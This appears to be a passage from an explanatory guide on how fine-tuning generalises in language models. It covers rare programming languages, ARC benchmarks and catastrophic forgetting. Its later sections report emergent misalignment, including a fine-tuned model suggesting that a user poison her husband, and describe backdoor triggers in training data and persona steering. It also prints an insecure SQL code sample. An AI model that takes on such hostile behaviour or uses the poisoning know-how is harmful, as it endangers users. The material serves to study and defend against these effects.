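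GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was as a sequence of words. It decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. The procedure within each task was the same, so a harder rule can't explain the difference. However, someone who has decoded half the letters of an ordinary sentence can use them to guess the rest, which is not possible with a string of random words or stock codes.

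Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-type models pretrained on the Pile, a public collection of text in which they could count frequencies directly. On arithmetic and unit conversion with a few demonstrations, the models were more accurate when the numbers in a question were common in the Pile. In some cases, accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers was over 70 percentage points higher than on the least common tenth. This is a correlation, and common numbers may also be easier to work with, for instance because they are small or round, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap is due to frequency itself.

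All these models came before reasoning models. Tests in little-used programming languages include newer models, and some also compare prompting with fine-tuning.

### New programming languages

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, studied Gleam and MoonBit, two recent languages with few public programs. Both resemble mainstream languages, so a large drop in performance is more likely to come from rarity than from difficulty. The researchers translated 227 hard problems into nine languages. GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models solved 59% to 89% of them in Python and Java, 27% to 84% in less common languages such as Lua and Haskell, and about 1% or less in Gleam and MoonBit. Even o3-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 88.9% in Python to 0.2% in Gleam. Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, which suggests that the models often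 had a workable method but couldn't write it in valid code.

The researchers then compared ways of teaching the languages to Qwen 2.5 Coder, which has 32 billion weights. The table gives the share of hard problems solved.

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the problem only | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar functions in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Relevant documentation in the prompt | 0.9% | 7.1% |
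| Fine-tuning on described functions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pretraining on all code and documentation | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pretraining, then added instruction-following | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Training helped more than prompting, but none of the methods came close to the model's 70.6% in Python. Further pretraining had more Gleam data than fine-tuning, 28.3 million tokens compared with 3.6 million, because fine-tuning needs a description paired with each function. The prompts held only five functions at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what many-shot prompting could do.

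The last row uses a shortcut. Further pretraining started from the base version of the model, which has not learned to follow instructions. Giagnorio and colleagues added the difference between the developer's two released versions:

W_new = W_Gleam + (W_instruct − W_base)

Here W_Gleam stands for the base weights after further pretraining on Gleam. The addition needed no training and doubled the Gleam score. A company with a private language could do the same with any model whose base and instruction-tuned weights are both public.

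### Languages that are rare and difficult

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on five programming languages designed to be strange. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models solved all 80 of the benchmark's short problems in Python and JavaScript. With the documentation in the prompt, no model scored above 11.2% in any of the five esoteric languages.

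Three demonstrations raised the best score in each language by an average of only 0.8 points, and the average over all models and languages by about a quarter of a point. The 11.2% came from letting the model see error messages and try again up to five times.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures mainly to scarce training data, arguing that difficulty alone shouldn't cause such a collapse because models solve far harder problems in mathematics. But those problems don't require writing in a language like Brainfuck, and the results across languages don't fit the argument well. Befunge, which lays out its instructions on a two-dimensional grid, has fewer public repositories than Whitespace (86 against 125), yet models did best in Befunge and scored zero in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra concede that a causal claim would require inventing a language of matched complexity and deliberately varying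 how much of it models see in training.

Later in 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models tools for the same problems in four of the languages. The model could edit files, run programs as often as it liked and keep its work from one problem to the next. It had three chances to submit each solution for hidden tests. Two models took part in both studies:

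| Language | GPT-5.4, best prompt | GPT-5.4 with tools | Kimi K2.5, best prompt | Kimi K2.5 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The jump for GPT-5.4 is unlikely to come from new training, since both studies used the same model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored only 13.8% on Brainfuck in an earlier test reported on the EsoLang-Bench website, so the set-up and the model both matter a lot.

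The strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language at all. They wrote Python programs that generate it. To print the letter A, for instance, a Brainfuck program has to add 1 to a cell 65 times and then output the cell, which one line of Python can arrange:

```
print("+" * 65 + ".")
```

For larger programs, Python can keep track of which cell holds which number. When the researchers forbade this approach, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for GPT-5.4. The agents thus turned a task with low coverage into one with high coverage. Even 29 solved problems is well above what prompting achieved, so practice with a working interpreter also helped GPT-5.4 write Brainfuck directly.

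Written advice to use this strategy did almost nothing for weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. When Sharma and colleagues supplied a small library of working Python helpers that contained no solutions, Sonnet solved 64. Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. The Sonnet result resembles the one in base 9, where GPT-4 used worked examples much better than a stated rule. Neither study tried fine-tuning on the esoteric languages.

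### ARC puzzles and training at test time

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles designed so that each needs its own rule. A puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models receive the colours as numbers. A very easy puzzle might be:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
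4 0 0   0 0 4      0 0 7   7 0 0      2 2 0
4 4 0 → 0 4 4      0 0 0 → 0 0 0      0 2 0 → ?
0 0 0   0 0 0      1 0 0   0 0 1      0 0 5
```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right. Only an exactly correct grid counts, and the solver gets two attempts.

The examples already form a few-shot prompt, but Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, also used them as training data. For each puzzle, their method works as follows:

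1. Leave out one example and ask for its output, with the others as demonstrations. The puzzle above gives two such exercises.
2. Rotate, reflect or recolour the whole exercise to make more. Eight rotations and reflections turn the two exercises into 16.
3. Train a new LoRA on up to 250 exercises.
4. Solve the test grid with the original examples in the prompt, then discard the LoRA.

As in the experiments by Malu and colleagues, the model trains with demonstrations in its context. On a subset of 80 puzzles, it solved 11 fewer when trained on single pairs without demonstrations, and 16 fewer without the rotations and other changes.

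On the 400 puzzles of the public evaluation set, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model solved 18.3% with prompting and 47.1% with the new method. The researchers had already fine-tuned the prompted model on artificial puzzles. The higher score also includes a vote among answers to rotated and reflected versions of each test grid, so the extra training doesn't account for the whole gain. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports the two effects separately for another system on ARC's private puzzles. Voting multiplied accuracy by 2.6, and fine-tuning at test time multiplied it by a further 3.

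A second experiment by Akyürek and colleagues gives a fairer comparison of prompting and training. They tested the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on 27 language and reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with ten labelled examples per task, no earlier fine-tuning on similar tasks and no voting. Prompting scored 50.5%, ordinary fine-tuning on the examples 51.5%, and training with demonstrations in the context 57.8%. The gain varied by task. Scores for matching brackets improved greatly, but scores for evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, perhaps because that task depends on working through steps that the training examples didn't include.

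Combined with a system that writes programs, the method scored 61.9% on the public ARC puzzles, close to the human average of 60.2%, but 47.5% on hidden puzzles. The researchers suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data, and acknowledge that Llama's pretraining may have included the public ones.

### From 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language models to handle tasks outside their pretraining. On the original puzzles, reasoning models soon overtook systems that used test-time training. Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%.

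In March 2025, the organisers released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but has harder rules. At the launch, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that plain language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in the single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle (quoted in Willison, 2025). Chollet and colleagues reported 3% for o3 in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

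ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with unfamiliar games. Its results show how much a score can depend on the software around the model, which controls the tools available to the model and the information kept between requests. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapted version, using the same weights, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Mowshowitz quotes corresponding scores of 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

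One explanation for the rise is that models now generalise further. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* supports this with a record of Astra's play, in which the model developed a compact notation for objects, positions and rules, kept notes on unfinished plans and built its own tools. Like the Python generators for Brainfuck, these are general methods for making an unfamiliar task manageable, and memorising puzzles wouldn't produce them.

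The other explanation is that developers now train models on such puzzles, a practice that had begun by 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* describes a program that generates unlimited new versions of the 400 training puzzles, and a leading entry whose developers had pretrained it on the public evaluation set and artificial puzzles. Keeping the test puzzles hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. According to a quote in a Hacker News comment, ARC's creator had expected a leading model to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on "how much it gets explicitly targeted".

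Both explanations can be partly true. In the experiments with function families, training on one kind of sum taught a small transformer to fit others, so practice on some puzzles could produce real ability on new ones. How far that ability extends is still unknown. The o3 model scored 82.8% on one set of grid puzzles and 3% on the next, which shows that a high score on one set need not carry over to another, though the second set was also harder and the two scores may come from different versions of o3.

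A developer could test this most directly by training two copies of a model, one with grid puzzles and games in its data and one without, and comparing them on hidden puzzles. If the copy trained without them did nearly as well, the rise in scores would reflect broader generalisation. Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can test models on new kinds of puzzle on the day the puzzles are released, before any developer has had time to train on them. The new puzzles would need to be about as hard for people as the old ones, so that a low score couldn't just reflect greater difficulty. If scores were low at first and then rose sharply in models trained after the release, while scores on other new puzzles stayed flat, targeted training would be the better explanation.

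## Training on insecure code and effects beyond the task

Training a model on some puzzles can make it better at others, but the effects of training can also spread in ways that developers don't want. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. A model is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend. The misalignment was "emergent" because the training data contained no such answers.

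### Six thousand answers with hidden flaws

The training set paired 6,000 requests for code with answers that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. An answer of this kind might be:

```
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The function finds a user by name, but someone who types a database command in place of a name may be able to read the whole table.

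After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. When a user complained about their husband, the fine-tuned model suggested poisoning him. The same question could get a harmless answer on one attempt and a malicious one on the next.

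GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. Some open models showed it too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four of them with LoRA on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another language model graded every answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

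| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Copies trained on good answers to the same kinds of question never exceeded 0.5%.

In Betley and colleagues' most informative control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner (Giordani, 2025, *Re-Emergent Misalignment*). Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Learning to write flawed code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it matters that the answer harms a user who asked for something else.

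Betley and colleagues also compared their models with ones fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions, such as what they wished for, much more often. One of the insecure-code models still refused to provide a recipe for napalm, so the effect is more than a reduced tendency to refuse.

### A trait from pretraining

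Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the fine-tuning loss by making harmful answers more probable, but it also changes the model's answers to other questions.

The ideal predictor for a mixture roughly illustrates this. Suppose a careful author leaves a hidden flaw in 5% of answers and a malicious author in 50%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of a malicious author by ten, so six of them turn odds of one in a million into even odds. If the user asks for flawed code to show a class, both authors supply it, and the odds don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't calculate odds, and most answers remained harmless after 6,000 examples, so this illustrates the direction of the effect but not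 its size. It also doesn't explain why training would favor a malicious author over an incompetent one, who would explain the flaws equally well.

To look for such characters inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. Then they strengthened or weakened each one directly:

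h′ = h + αd

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, d is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength. One feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned when α was positive and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies when α was negative. In pretraining text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature.

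Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect, but only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as promising worked.

This is strong evidence that such features can cause misalignment, but the evidence that they come from particular pretraining texts is weaker. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents, a stand-in for the undisclosed pretraining data, and found that the features responded to stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did, so the form of the text must matter as well as its subject.

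*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested the role of pretraining more directly by training models from scratch on artificial tasks. It reports that on the hardest task, misalignment spread further when the models had seen more of the misaligned behaviour in pretraining. The ratio of misalignment outside the trained task to misalignment on it rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

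### Other explanations and the problem of measurement

Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier safety training and returns the model to the behaviour it had after pretraining. In his tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the pretrained model and the misaligned one assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the safety-trained model assigned it a much lower probability. However, erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

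Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character. They tested 822 questions on 12 combinations of model and dataset. The closer a question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Ordinary prompts telling a model to be evil showed no such pattern. Training sets written as code caused about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice.

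Li and colleagues also extracted an internal "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model became more misaligned. This result is hard to reconcile with a single direction shared by all such models, although a persona whose strength varies from question to question could still produce the correlation with distance.

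Misalignment rates depend on how researchers score the answers. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual artistic tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of about 5% therefore means little unless the same judge has also scored a model trained on comparable harmless data. The rates of 17% to 35% in Vetter and colleagues' experiment are more convincing because their controls stayed near zero.

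### Narrow examples in a prompt

Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without training, as Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025). Vetter and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that the effect isn't specific to fine-tuning.

Later work suggests that whether examples in a prompt can produce such effects depends on the examples. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* examines a related effect, in which fine-tuning a model on harmless facts about an unnamed historical figure leads it to answer unrelated questions as that person. Examples in the prompt also produced this kind of effect for some datasets, but not for three others, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names.

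A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the prompt. If the shop finds a bad demonstration and deletes it, the next request is unaffected. Until then, a prompt sent with every request can cause the problem every time.

Removing misalignment from a fine-tuned model requires more training or a return to an earlier copy. More training can work quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it for 35 steps, with four correct examples per step. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were good health advice. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours remained above their original level even after 180 steps.

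### Inoculation prompting

Training data sometimes contains a behaviour that a developer doesn't want the model to adopt in general. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to the training inputs an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Their simplest experiment used mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 wrote in Spanish and in capitals. When the training inputs included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

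The instruction works by making the Spanish less surprising. If it raises the probability of a Spanish token from 0.01 to 0.95, the upward push that training gives that token's score, which equals one minus its probability, falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Training then has little left to change, and what the model does learn about Spanish may depend on the instruction being present.

For insecure code, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It nearly eliminated broad misalignment, while the model still learned to write insecure code. The same instruction worked with examples of cheating on tasks and with the unusual artistic tastes. A longer instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked for insecure code, but a closely matched version that didn't mention errors did not, so the effect depends on the instruction's meaning. Tan and colleagues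 think the request for teaching material in the original control works the same way, by giving the model a reason to expect insecure code.

One experiment tested whether learned associations are enough by first teaching a Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to later training inputs then limited the spread of Spanish about as well as naming the language did. Adding "You are Alice" was less effective at limiting the spread of capitals.

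The method has several limits:

- Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and some instructions at test time, including a short one about writing code, brought the behaviour back.
- Small changes in wording mattered. Instructions that mentioned "malice" worked better than ones that only mentioned "evil".
- Suppressing one habit could weaken another. GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals less reliably when the instruction targeted Spanish.
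- The developer has to describe the unwanted behaviour, at least roughly, before training.

In one test, half of 12,000 coding examples had insecure answers and a secret trigger phrase in the request. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" prevented most of the misalignment the trigger would otherwise have caused. The researchers had to suspect that a trigger existed, but they didn't need to know the phrase or which examples contained it.

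### Forgetting

The forgetting that fine-tuning causes can affect a model's programming, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests, as well as its accuracy on known facts after training on new ones.

Several studies found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found this in Llama and Qwen models, with reinforcement learning matching or beating supervised fine-tuning on the new task. They attribute it to on-policy data, meaning the model's own attempts, as in the programming experiments. *RL's Razor* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, after training dozens of models with different settings. The further a model's output probabilities had moved from the original's, as measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*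 (2026) found that, in one small Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning taught the model the new task faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits behind old abilities.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from poor choices of learning rate and batch size. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, software tool use and American bar exam questions. For each task, they chose the settings that gave the highest sum of the change in the new task's score and the change in the average score on nine older abilities. The table also shows self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes an answer while a copy of the model that can see the correct answer supplies the target probabilities.

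| New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

When the researchers chose settings only by the chemistry score, fine-tuning gained another 2.2 percentage points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 elsewhere.

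In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, fine-tuning with gentler settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused almost no forgetting. This weakens the claim that on-policy training is necessary, but it doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, which had already compared the methods across many settings. The bar exam results also still favour the on-policy method.

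Joshi and colleagues did not test LoRA. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learns less of the new task than full fine-tuning but forgets less of what the model could already do (*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, 2024). LoRA doesn't prevent effects outside the task, though. All of Vetter and colleagues' misaligned models were trained with LoRA, and Wang and colleagues mention another experiment in which rank-1 LoRA on a single matrix was enough to cause misalignment.

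Hallucination detection gives a more ordinary example. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, to find false statements in texts and errors in records of AI agents at work. The training set had 5,000 pairs, each with a correct version and one containing a planted error. Both models improved on new examples from the same benchmark. On tests from other sources, they improved substantially on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records.

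The benchmark covers both languages and both kinds of material, so the models got worse at versions of the task they had trained for. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the planted errors differed from those in the other tests. A team that tested only on its own held-out examples would have seen only improvements.

Replay, which mixes earlier kinds of data into the fine-tuning set, is the best-supported remedy besides a lower learning rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting, and that low learning rates also help but need many more training steps. Outsiders seldom have the pretraining data, but a language model can write a substitute. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using both kinds of data to train Jupiter-N, a 2026 model built on Nemotron 3 Super, by combining original training data with conversations and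 reasoning that the unmodified model had generated.

### Checks before use

How much testing the shop needs depends on what its model can output. If the shop's program accepts only "billing", "delivery" or "fault", hostile advice can't reach a customer. If the model also drafts replies, the shop should test them, even though it trained the model only on labels.

The basic check is to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same tests, including some for abilities the training never touched. The tests should require written answers, because Joshi and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable while performance fell elsewhere, mostly in programming, mathematics, following instructions and safety. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved indicated this decline. A full set of tests may not be necessary. Three tests, covering general knowledge,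 mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine on each of the three tasks.

Testing for misalignment requires open-ended questions and repeated sampling. If 1% of answers are harmful, 240 independent samples have a 9% chance of including no harmful answers, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as uneven across questions, so 300 answers to varied questions are more informative than 300 answers to one. The judge that scores the fine-tuned model's answers should also score those of the original model and, if possible, a copy fine-tuned on harmless data of the same form.

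Some of the questions should resemble the training data in subject and form. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that even well-behaved training examples can cause misaligned answers in a related area, with no large increase in misalignment on general alignment tests. For the shop, that could mean asking about dangerous faults in kettles as well as about philosophy.

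The tests should also use the instructions that will accompany real requests, since an instruction can bring back behaviour that inoculation had suppressed. Ordinary sampling is unlikely to find a secret trigger, so data from an untrusted source needs inspection before training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The "toxic persona" feature became more active with only 5% bad answers, when behavioural tests still detected no misalignment, so a team with access to a model's internal activity could use it as an early warning.
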